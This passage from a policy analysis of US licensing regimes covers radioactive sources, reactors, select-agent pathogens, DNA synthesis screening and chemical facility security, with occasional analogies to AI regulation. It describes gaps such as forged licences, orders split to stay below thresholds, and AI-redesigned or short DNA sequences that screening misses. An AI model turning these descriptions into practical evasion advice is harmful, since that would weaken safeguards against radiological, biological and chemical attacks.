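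For a report published in 2016, GAO tested whether such visits worked. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, investigators applied for a licence three times in the first half of 2015, each time under a different company name. Officials rejected two applications but granted the third. GAO used the licence to secure an order for a category 3 source, then altered the licence and secured an order for another from a second supplier. Together the sources would have reached category 2. The NRC gave officials more training in conducting visits and set up working groups to consider tighter checks on category 3 licences.

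In the most recent test, GAO used a forged licence instead of applying for one. Beginning in 2020, it set up five shell companies with their own websites, according to the NRC. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators sent the forged licence to two suppliers, paid their invoices and had category 3 material shipped to them. They refused the packages on delivery so that the material went back safely. According to The Washington Times (2024), the rules would have required a check that the licence was genuine if they had tried to buy category 1 or 2 material.

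A buyer can exploit this gap by splitting an order. Two sources that each contain six times the dangerous amount are category 3 individually, but together they contain twelve times that amount, which is category 2. A licensee who stored them together would have to follow the stricter category 2 rules, but a supplier who sees only one order would not know that those rules applied.

GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require suppliers to verify category 3 licences with the issuing authority, and that it make licences harder to forge. The NRC agreed with the verification recommendation and drafted a rule, but in March 2024 the commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision, so the rule failed. They had taken no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed tests of QR codes and other security features for licences, and expected to finish them in early 2027.

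GAO's three small tests show that stricter vetting of applicants is not enough if sellers accept forged documents. Verifying each sale with the regulator would close that gap and cost little compared with the possible damage. The tests cannot show how often a real criminal would succeed, because there were only three and the investigators knew the system well.

The NRC is reluctant partly because it treats prompt deaths and other direct effects of radiation as the main consequences of a dirty bomb, as it said in a statement to The Washington Times. On that view, category 3 sources are a modest danger. But GAO estimates that dispersing one could cause billions of dollars of social and economic damage. In 2021, a National Academies committee found that the categories ignore long-term health risks and economic harm, and advised the NRC to start tracking category 3 sources, according to Homeland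 Security Today's *Use of Radioactive Materials in Commercial Applications Has Increased by 30 Percent*. The committee has the better argument, since most of the cost of a dirty bomb would probably come from evacuation and cleanup.

### Licences to build and run a reactor

A reactor needs a facility licence as well as a licence for its fuel. Under Part 50, a company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design and a site analysis. Once the design is complete, the company applies for an operating licence, and it cannot load fuel until the NRC grants one. The people who operate the controls must also be licensed individually.

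This sequence lets the NRC examine a design again after engineers have worked out the details, but a company can spend billions on a plant before it knows whether it will be allowed to run it. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in 1984 at a cost of about $6 billion. State and county officials refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant never operated commercially. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence under Part 52, in which the NRC approves construction and operation together. Before loading fuel, the company must show that it built what the NRC approved.

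In March 2026 the NRC added a third route, Part 53, which suits a wider range of reactor designs. It has also proposed a simpler route, Part 57, for microreactors, which are small enough for companies to build in large numbers.

### Paying for an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes financial protection a condition of a reactor licence. It combines licensing with liability to reduce the judgment-proof problem.

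The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in annual instalments of about $25 million. With around 95 reactors, this adds some $15 billion. The total, including a surcharge for legal costs, is roughly $16 billion, and the Price-Anderson Act caps liability at that amount. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further action. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

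In exchange for the cap, the companies involved give up most of their usual defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims need not prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers and builders, so victims can be paid without first working out which company was at fault.

Shavell's analysis helps explain how this affects safety. The scheme makes far more money available to victims than many operators could raise alone, but the company that caused the accident contributes no more to the shared fund than a company with a perfect record. Nobody pays for damage above the cap, and compensation after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has come to several times the American limit. Critics therefore see the cap as a subsidy, since operators do not pay to insure against the worst outcomes. Owners still have a strong incentive to avoid an accident, because they would lose the reactor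 itself, and the shared fund gives them a reason to watch each other. But liability on this scale does not by itself make operators take enough care against the worst accidents, so the scheme relies on the NRC to set and enforce safety standards.

### Did licensing make reactors slow and expensive?

Many in the industry believe that the NRC has enforced those standards in too burdensome a way. In NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. He complained that his company spent its time "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

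*Executive Order 14300* (Trump, 2025) made the fullest official case against the NRC. Trump wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Since 1978 the NRC has authorised far fewer, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it earns more from longer reviews. Trump also argued that the agency tries to remove tiny risks from nuclear power while ignoring the pollution from the energy sources that people use instead.

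This last point has some merit. If an NRC official approves an unsafe reactor, any resulting accident is visible and the official may get the blame. If an official delays a safe one, nobody can identify the people who fell ill from the smoke of a coal plant that stayed open. A licensing agency is therefore likely to be too cautious unless its rules make it consider the harm caused by refusal.

The figures on reactors are weaker evidence, because companies did not build most of the reactors that the NRC authorised after 1978, and the agency cannot be blamed for those as it could be for a refusal. Cheap natural gas made nuclear power less competitive and forced about a dozen existing reactors to close. The two reactors that entered operation, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took much longer to build than to license. Their owners applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and received it in February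 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, many billions of dollars over budget. Some of the construction delay may be due to regulation, since builders need NRC approval for certain design changes, but one project is not enough to determine how much.

A more technical dispute concerns how the NRC measures harm from radiation. It assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level:

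extra risk = constant × dose

Under this linear no-threshold model, halving even a tiny dose halves the risk it brings. The NRC therefore required licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when already under the legal limit. Trump called the model scientifically unsound and told the agency to consider fixed limits instead. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC reconsidered the model and disagreed, concluding that the evidence does not support a level below which radiation is definitely safe. The agency kept the model but proposed in July 2026 to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement, which it thought had led to excessive caution. This distinction is reasonable, because the model can be the best available estimate of risk without obliging a company to spend money on every further reduction.

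### The overhaul ordered in May 2025

Trump ordered the NRC to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within eighteen, by 23 November 2026. The agency must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months and on one to keep an existing reactor running within a year, and its hourly fees must be capped. It must also consider using general licences for microreactors or their components. Congress had already told the agency, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

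In March 2026 the NRC said it would meet the deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By 1 September this looked unlikely. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled from the agency's own schedule, listed most of the outstanding final rules for January to March 2027, including the revisions to materials licensing, physical security and radiation protection. The largest proposal was a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) described as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The final version was due on 26 February 2027.

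Other changes are further along. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from reactors built under the Departments of Energy and Defense. On 3 November it published new procedures for hearings in which opponents challenge an application. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency expects most hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest under six. Two weeks later it published a rule to narrow the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

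Some projects will need no NRC licence at first. The Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise certain reactors themselves. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* describes a proposal that would also exempt pilot fuel plants authorised by the Department of Energy while they serve non-commercial purposes. The plants would need an NRC licence before selling fuel commercially, but the NRC could focus on matters the department had not already reviewed.

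The NRC says the overhaul is working. In POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), it cited the first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, and a licence renewal completed in under 12 months. The NRC can evidently decide faster, but it is too early to tell whether its decisions are as sound as before, because a mistake in reviewing a reactor might not appear until years after the reactor starts.

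Critics doubt that the agency has the staff to work at this speed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other opponents of the data-sharing rule feared that it would weaken independent review. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate each application itself and hold applicants to the same safety requirements. Trump's order also directs the agency to facilitate nuclear power as part of its mission, which partly restores the combination of roles that Congress ended in 1974.

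## Dangerous pathogens and toxins: from controlling transfers to controlling possession

Federal law has restricted private possession of plutonium since 1946, but until 2001 it let almost anyone keep plague bacteria at home. A 1989 statute made it a crime to possess a pathogen for use as a weapon, but prosecutors had to prove that purpose. Congress first regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens, and regulated possession itself only after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

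### The Harris case and the laws that followed

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository that supplies microbes to scientists. He used someone else's credentials and said he needed the bacteria for a book on defence against biological warfare. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*, he might have succeeded if he had not phoned a few days later to ask about his order. The employee who took the call became suspicious and told the authorities. Federal agents reached Harris's house in Ohio the day after the bacteria arrived.

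The authorities then struggled to find a suitable charge. *PLA_gue Germ Terrorism*, a 1995 mailing-list summary of a Washington Post article, says prosecutors were amazed that possessing the bacteria was not illegal. Harris was first charged with receiving stolen property, which carried a maximum of 18 months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that he got 18 months' probation and an order to stop saying he worked for the CIA. Because his crime was lying to the supplier, a scientist with genuine credentials could have bought the same vials legally.

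The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a short official history, credits the Harris case with prompting section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. That section required laboratories that shipped or received listed germs to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and document each transfer. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to tell anyone. The government therefore had no complete list of holders in October 2001, when letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five.

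Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from holding listed agents. It also made it a crime to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required every holder of a listed agent to register unless exempt. Knowingly holding one without registration now carries up to five years in prison, even if the holder meant no harm. The CDC published its first possession rules in December 2002. In November 2003 the agencies had to start issuing provisional certificates, according to a notice reproduced by vLex.

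### How the Select Agent Program works

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC handles threats to people under 42 CFR Part 73. APHIS handles threats to plants under 7 CFR Part 331 and threats to animals under 9 CFR Part 121. Some agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, appear on both agencies' lists.

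The list is the core of the programme. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) maintains the part for human diseases, which has 36 entries, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus, plague and ricin. According to a rule in the Federal Register, officials deciding what to add consider how easily an agent spreads, whether doctors can treat it, and how easy it is to produce or genetically modify. The agencies put the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse in Tier 1, which has stricter rules. HHS exempts a germ that is still in its natural environment, so a rancher whose cattle catch anthrax does not become an unlicensed holder. It can also exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if someone restores its virulence.

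A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent submits a form describing its building, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit the laboratory. The law calls this process registration, but it works as a licence because the laboratory may acquire the agent only after it receives a certificate, which it must usually renew every three years.

Each laboratory appoints a responsible official, who has the authority to enforce the rules on site, arranges yearly internal inspections and reports to the government. Inspectors therefore have one person to hold to account, though the official is supposed to police their own employer.

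The FBI checks that official and everyone else who seeks access. It searches criminal, immigration and other records for the disqualifications listed in the statute, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use or illegal presence in the country. An approval lasts three years. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the latest available, lists 4,210 approvals and 18 refusals that year. Four of the people refused access appealed unsuccessfully.

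A records check can't detect a dangerous person with a clean record. In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army researcher who worked with anthrax bacteria, had sent the anthrax letters. He had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

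A registered laboratory needs approval before each transfer, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. If they find serious problems, the agencies can suspend or revoke the registration, seek fines or refer the matter to the FBI.

### Small amounts of toxin

The rules set no minimum quantity for living agents, because a few cells or virus particles can multiply into any amount. Model weights pose the same problem. A toxin does not reproduce, so the agencies can exempt quantities too small to threaten many people.

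The current limits in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Permissible Toxin Amounts* are all higher than those in *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation*, an official 2008 list.

| Toxin | Limit in 2008 (mg) | Current limit (mg) |
|--|--|--|
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 0.5 | 1 |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins | 5 | 100 |
| Conotoxins (only the short, paralytic alpha type today) | 100 | 200 |
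| Saxitoxin | 100 | 500 |
| Tetrodotoxin | 100 | 500 |
| Abrin | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ricin | 100 | 1,000 |
| Diacetoxyscirpenol | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| T-2 toxin | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The limit for ricin is a thousand times the limit for botulinum toxin, which is far more poisonous. The limits roughly follow potency, much as the nuclear formula gives plutonium more weight than uranium-235, but the toxin rules do not add different toxins together. The limits also apply to each lead researcher separately, so a department with ten of them could hold 10 grams of ricin without registering. To reduce the risk, HHS requires anyone who transfers an exempt amount to identify the recipient, record why they need the toxin and report suspicious activity.

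### What the inspectors find

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but referred one organisation for possible fines. They also notified the FBI of 14 security matters, one of which was a suspected phishing email. For 2025, the programme lists 164 final inspection reports, which took an average of 19 business days to issue.

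Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. According to a summary by the Federal Select Agent Program, one laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor record-keeping. Laboratories also submitted 273 reports of releases, none of which made anyone ill. Releases include any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet.

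Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of these releases and employed 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment as a precaution. Most reported exposures therefore happen outside the places the agencies license. Most unregistered laboratories that handle listed agents are diagnostic ones, which often learn what is in a patient's sample only after someone has opened it on an ordinary bench. The law lets them handle these agents without registering as long as they report what they find and promptly destroy or transfer it. The figures do not prove that registration makes laboratories safer, since registered laboratories know what they are handling before they start.

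Some holders do not know what they have. In 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. Federal officials have recorded at least 100 discoveries of listed agents in unregistered facilities since 2003. Registration depends on holders coming forward, so it can miss agents they have forgotten about.

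The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003, and no illness among the public from work in registered laboratories. Serious laboratory accidents were also rare before 2003, so it is difficult to know how much of this good record is due to the rules.

### Thomas Butler's missing vials

Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria had disappeared from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. He eventually told them that he had destroyed the vials by accident.

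Prosecutors charged Butler with 69 crimes. The jury convicted him on 47 counts, according to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005). Of these, 44 concerned research contracts, mainly payments from drug companies that he had hidden from the university. The university had begun looking into those contracts before he reported the vials. The other three concerned a parcel of plague bacteria he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence, labelled "laboratory materials". The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of nine counts of illegally transporting plague.

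Butler received two years in prison. The judge could have given him nine, according to *Butler Gambles on Appeal* (Malakoff, 2004). Butler pleaded that the bacteria belonged to Tanzania and had arrived safely, and that nobody had been harmed, according to a U.S. District Court transcript. Many scientists supported him, including the Nobel laureate Peter Agre, but the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in May 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

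The case is weak evidence about licensing possession, because the new rules were only just taking effect and all three plague convictions came from older rules on exports and hazardous cargo. But it does show the limits of an inventory of bacteria. Missing vials are a reason to investigate, but a complete set does not show that the bacteria are secure, because a thief could take a trace from a vial, put the vial back and grow more elsewhere. An inventory is more useful at a nuclear plant, where balanced books mean that nobody has removed a large amount of material.

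### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that supplied killed spores for testing detection equipment. The Department of Defense found that Dugway had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad over about a decade. Some workers took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

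Dugway had a registration, approved staff and regular inspections, but the rules exempt dead agents. Dugway could therefore ship killed anthrax spores without approval, and the recipients did not need to register. The safety of these shipments depended on Dugway's own method of killing the spores and checking for survivors. When investigators retested 33 batches, 17 contained live anthrax.

The agencies changed the rules in 2017, and HHS now exempts a killed agent only if the laboratory has used a validated method and confirmed the result with a viability test. An AI law would need similarly strict testing before exempting a model whose developer had removed a dangerous capability, especially if others could restore it later.

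### Lists and functional definitions

A list tells a laboratory fairly clearly whether it needs a licence, but officials can list only what they already know about, and they can be slow to revise it. The most recent changes to the select agent list took effect in January 2025, after proposals published in 2020 and 2024. These changes removed five agents and moved Nipah virus to Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

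Synthetic DNA makes this weakness more serious. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had built live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered by mail. A person who can do this does not need to get a sample from anyone. HHS therefore regulates genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. It also regulates genetically modified versions of listed agents. But someone might change an agent so much that specialists disagree on whether it is still the same one, or build a dangerous new agent that has not been named.

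Congress tried to define a controlled virus by its gene sequence in 2004, when it set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for unauthorised possession of smallpox virus. The statute's definition of the virus includes any derivative with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. Some related viruses, including the one in the smallpox vaccine, are similar enough to raise doubts about whether the law covers them. A federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006, but Congress has kept the law.

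A functional definition would instead cover anything that can do a specified kind of harm, whatever its name or ancestry. To license organisms this way, a regulator would need to know what an unfamiliar sequence does. A National Academies committee concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be as dangerous as a listed agent, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. Virulence depends on many genes acting together, and on the host. The committee thought sequences could be used for the simpler task of deciding whether a piece of DNA belonged to an agent already on the list. AI tools have since become much better at predicting what single proteins do, so the finding may need revisiting, but predicting how a whole organism behaves is far harder.

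The Select Agent Program combines the two approaches. Scientists need extra permission for certain experiments on listed agents, such as giving one resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. The agencies received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on biological research relies much more on function. It covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The order names seven outcomes, such as helping an agent evade immunity or infect new species, and applies whether or not the agent is on a list. It stopped federal funding for such work in countries including China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the White House could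 write a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research funding for up to five years. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy in September 2025. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of pathogen studies while officials worked out which ones the definition covered.

A functional rule is harder to apply than a list of named pathogens. A scientist can check in a minute whether Ebola virus is on a list, but may not know whether an experiment will make a pathogen more transmissible until after doing it.

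### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most scientists buy their DNA from specialist companies, which gives governments another place to intervene. Before making anything, a company can compare the order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Rules requiring these checks regulate transfers, as the 1996 Act did, but the DNA being transferred is a set of instructions that the customer may be able to use to make an agent.

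For years this screening was voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, complains that companies that skip the checks can win the business. He also warns that comparing orders with known pathogens works less well when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its harmful function. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this in 2025 by using AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, and some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After software updates, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, but a determined person could still look for the ones they miss.

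The Biden administration issued a DNA screening framework in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the Trump administration dropped it in 2025 and promised something stronger. The framework's status was still confusing in October 2026. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) still expected that companies would have to start judging sequences by function instead of resemblance on 13 October. Ram noted that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

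The replacement came on 5 November 2026, more than a year after the deadline in Trump's order. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the details from the journal *Science*. Federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by mid-October 2027.

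Biosecurity specialists quoted by 王 welcomed the policy but found several gaps:

- Suppliers need not screen sequences shorter than 50 bases, so Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that someone could order many short pieces from different companies.
- The policy covers only researchers with federal money.
- It applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back but do not have to.
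- The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee much of the work, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that it will have enough money.

Buyers of radioactive sources can split their orders in the same way. DNA companies could detect split orders by sharing order information, though many customers would object to rivals learning what they were working on.

Only Congress can extend the duty to screen to everyone, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan 2026 bill, would require all suppliers to screen orders and customers, and a California bill, AB 1864, has a similar aim. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*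 reports that the signatories worry that AI is reducing the expertise needed to make biological weapons, although evidence on how much it helps novices is still limited.

An American law would not bind foreign suppliers directly, and according to ChinaTalk, about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market could push foreign companies to screen as well. This would work least well on small suppliers that do not want American customers.

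### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Many scientists complain that the rules make research on dangerous diseases slow and expensive. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than pay to guard it. In a 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the government acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. It created Tier 1 so that the strictest security would apply only to the most dangerous agents.

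Applications can take years. Officials began 2024 with 12 still pending from earlier years, including two from 2019. They approved one of those two in 2024, and the applicant withdrew the other. Registered laboratories also had to get approval for 960 changes that year, more than half of them to their planned work.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 247 registered organisations in 2019, according to an archived program page, and 230 in 2024. In the ten years to 2024, 105 organisations withdrew. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but the rules could still have led them to leave. A university that found the rules too expensive might end its research and then truthfully say it no longer needed the agents.

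The best evidence comes from *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues, which examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the new laws. After 2002, the numbers of papers and authors rose, and institutions collaborated more. But scientists left the field at a higher rate than those studying a comparable unlisted bacterium, and each paper cost two to five times as much in federal grants as before.

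The laws therefore did not cause a general collapse in research, though a large increase in funding after the anthrax letters may have hidden some of the damage. The new funding also makes the rise in cost hard to interpret, because some of the money went to new laboratories and inexperienced teams, which would have produced fewer papers per dollar under any rules. The study also could not include experiments that nobody proposed because the paperwork looked too daunting.

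The agencies have tried to reduce the burden by shortening the list. APHIS (2024) announced the removal of five agents in December 2024 and said that more organisations should now be able to research them safely and improve control of the diseases they cause. Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, and they were the agents most often registered with the CDC in 2024. The number of registered laboratories may therefore fall again even if no laboratory stops its work.

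## Hazardous chemicals and explosives: thresholds that rely on self-reporting

From 2007 to 2023, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in Part 27 of Title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governed security at American sites that held dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote the rules, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. CFATS relied on each site to measure and report its own stock. A chemical plant could acquire the chemicals before telling the government, whereas a laboratory must have a certificate before it acquires anthrax bacteria.

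### How the chemical programme worked

The Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) required any facility to report if it held any of 322 listed chemicals at or above that chemical's threshold. DHS chose chemicals that someone could release on site, steal for use elsewhere or use for sabotage. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a leaflet on ammonium nitrate, a "facility" could be a large company or a single individual. It had to report within 60 days of receiving the chemical, however briefly it kept the stock.

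The process had five steps:

1. The facility filled in an online survey, called a Top-Screen, about its chemicals.
2. DHS placed it in one of four risk tiers or told it that it was not high-risk.
3. A high-risk facility sent in an assessment of its weak points, which DHS used to confirm or change the tier.
4. The facility wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity. It could choose its own measures if DHS judged them good enough.
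5. Inspectors visited before DHS approved the plan, and returned later to check that the facility was following it.

Most holders only had to register. The government screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Those facilities needed approval for their security plans, which resembled a licence, except that they could keep the chemicals while they waited. In 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the 3,120 plans in its queue. DHS simplified its procedures and cleared the backlog by the end of 2016.

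Facilities that did report often made mistakes. DHS originally asked those with toxic chemicals to calculate how far a dangerous cloud might spread. *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019) reports that GAO checked a random sample of 475 facilities and estimated that about 4,200 nationwide had miscalculated the distance. From October 2016, DHS collected the underlying data and did the calculation itself. This is a sensible division of work, because a company knows what is in its tanks but may not know how to model a gas cloud, and it has a reason to prefer a short distance.

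### The West Fertilizer explosion

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, does not burn by itself, but it feeds a fire and can explode if it is hot and confined or contaminated. *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the federal Chemical Safety Board, found that the company's wooden storage bins had probably contaminated the fertiliser and made it easier to detonate.

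The company held up to 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate at the time, about 60 times the CFATS threshold of 2,000 pounds. It had never sent DHS a Top-Screen, and DHS did not know the plant had any ammonium nitrate until the explosion. The company reported afterwards, when DHS told it to, and DHS issued no citation.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the company had broken the reporting rule, but DHS was less sure. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) explains that the 2,000-pound threshold counted only fertiliser in transportable containers, such as bulk bags and tank cars. DHS never visited the site after the explosion and did not know how much of the stock had been in such containers. The rules for ammonium nitrate were as follows:

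| Type | Danger | Threshold (pounds) | What counts |
|--|--|--|--|
| Explosive grade | Release on site | 5,000 | All stock |
| Explosive grade | Theft | 400 | Packaged stock only |
| Fertiliser grade | Theft | 2,000 | Packaged stock only |

CFATS set no threshold for the risk that fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate would explode on site, so a dealer could keep any amount loose in a wooden bin without having to report it. The company probably had to file a Top-Screen anyway, because it also held 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas with a threshold of 10,000 pounds.

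Other officials had the information that DHS lacked. In 2012 the company told the state of Texas that it had 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. It had also registered its ammonia with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so DHS could have noticed that the report was missing by comparing its list with the EPA's.

It is uncertain whether a report to DHS would have prevented the disaster. CFATS inspectors looked for weak security rather than fire hazards, and the Chemical Safety Board says only that a visit might have drawn attention to how the company stored its fertiliser. Security may still have been relevant, because in 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, though the board had not determined the cause.

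The main federal rules on chemical accidents did not cover ammonium nitrate. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had an accident rule that covered ammonia but exempted retailers. It counted any business that made more than half its income from sales to end users as a retailer, including bulk dealers that sold to farmers. In 2015 OSHA narrowed the exemption, which would have brought more than 3,800 additional sites under the rule, by the industry's count. A federal appeals court annulled the change the next year because OSHA had not consulted the public first.

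Liability offered little protection either. The company had $1 million of liability insurance, and the damage came to well over $100 million. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, which can arise even when a company isn't reckless. The Chemical Safety Board found that the owners had promptly fixed earlier breaches of environmental and transport rules once inspectors pointed them out, so they may not have known about CFATS.

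### Finding holders who never reported

After the explosion, DHS compared its records with lists from Texas and sent letters to 106 facilities that might have failed to report. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria. GAO compared three lists for Texas and found 189 facilities that had reported ammonium nitrate to at least one authority. Only 52 had reported to DHS, and 17 were on all three lists.

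Two overlapping lists can give a rough estimate of how many holders are on neither. In Alabama, 57 facilities had reported to the state and 71 to DHS, including 37 that had reported to both. The DHS list therefore contained 37 of the 57 facilities on the state list, or 65 per cent. If it also contained 65 per cent of all holders, the total would be:

71 ÷ (37/57) ≈ 109

The two lists together included 91 facilities, so about 18 would have reported to nobody. This method, which ecologists also use to count fish, assumes that being on one list doesn't change a facility's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here, because a business that ignores one form may well ignore the other, in which case the number that reported to nobody is higher. But the two authorities also had different thresholds and exemptions, so some facilities were missing from a list because they didn't have to report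 to that authority.

In a much larger national search, DHS contacted just over 3,000 facilities, more than 1,500 of which had already reported, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog. By July 2015, according to Anderson, DHS had identified about 1,000 that should have reported but had not. The search continued for years. CISA's *CFATS Outreach Implementation Plan* describes a comparison of 16 databases with past reports that identified 439 more possible holders. The agency also approached industries it had seldom dealt with, such as wineries, breweries and fish hatcheries. In the 2018 fiscal year, nearly 1,300 of the 8,800 facilities that filed a Top-Screen were doing so for the first time. Some had only just acquired the chemicals, but others may have been years late.

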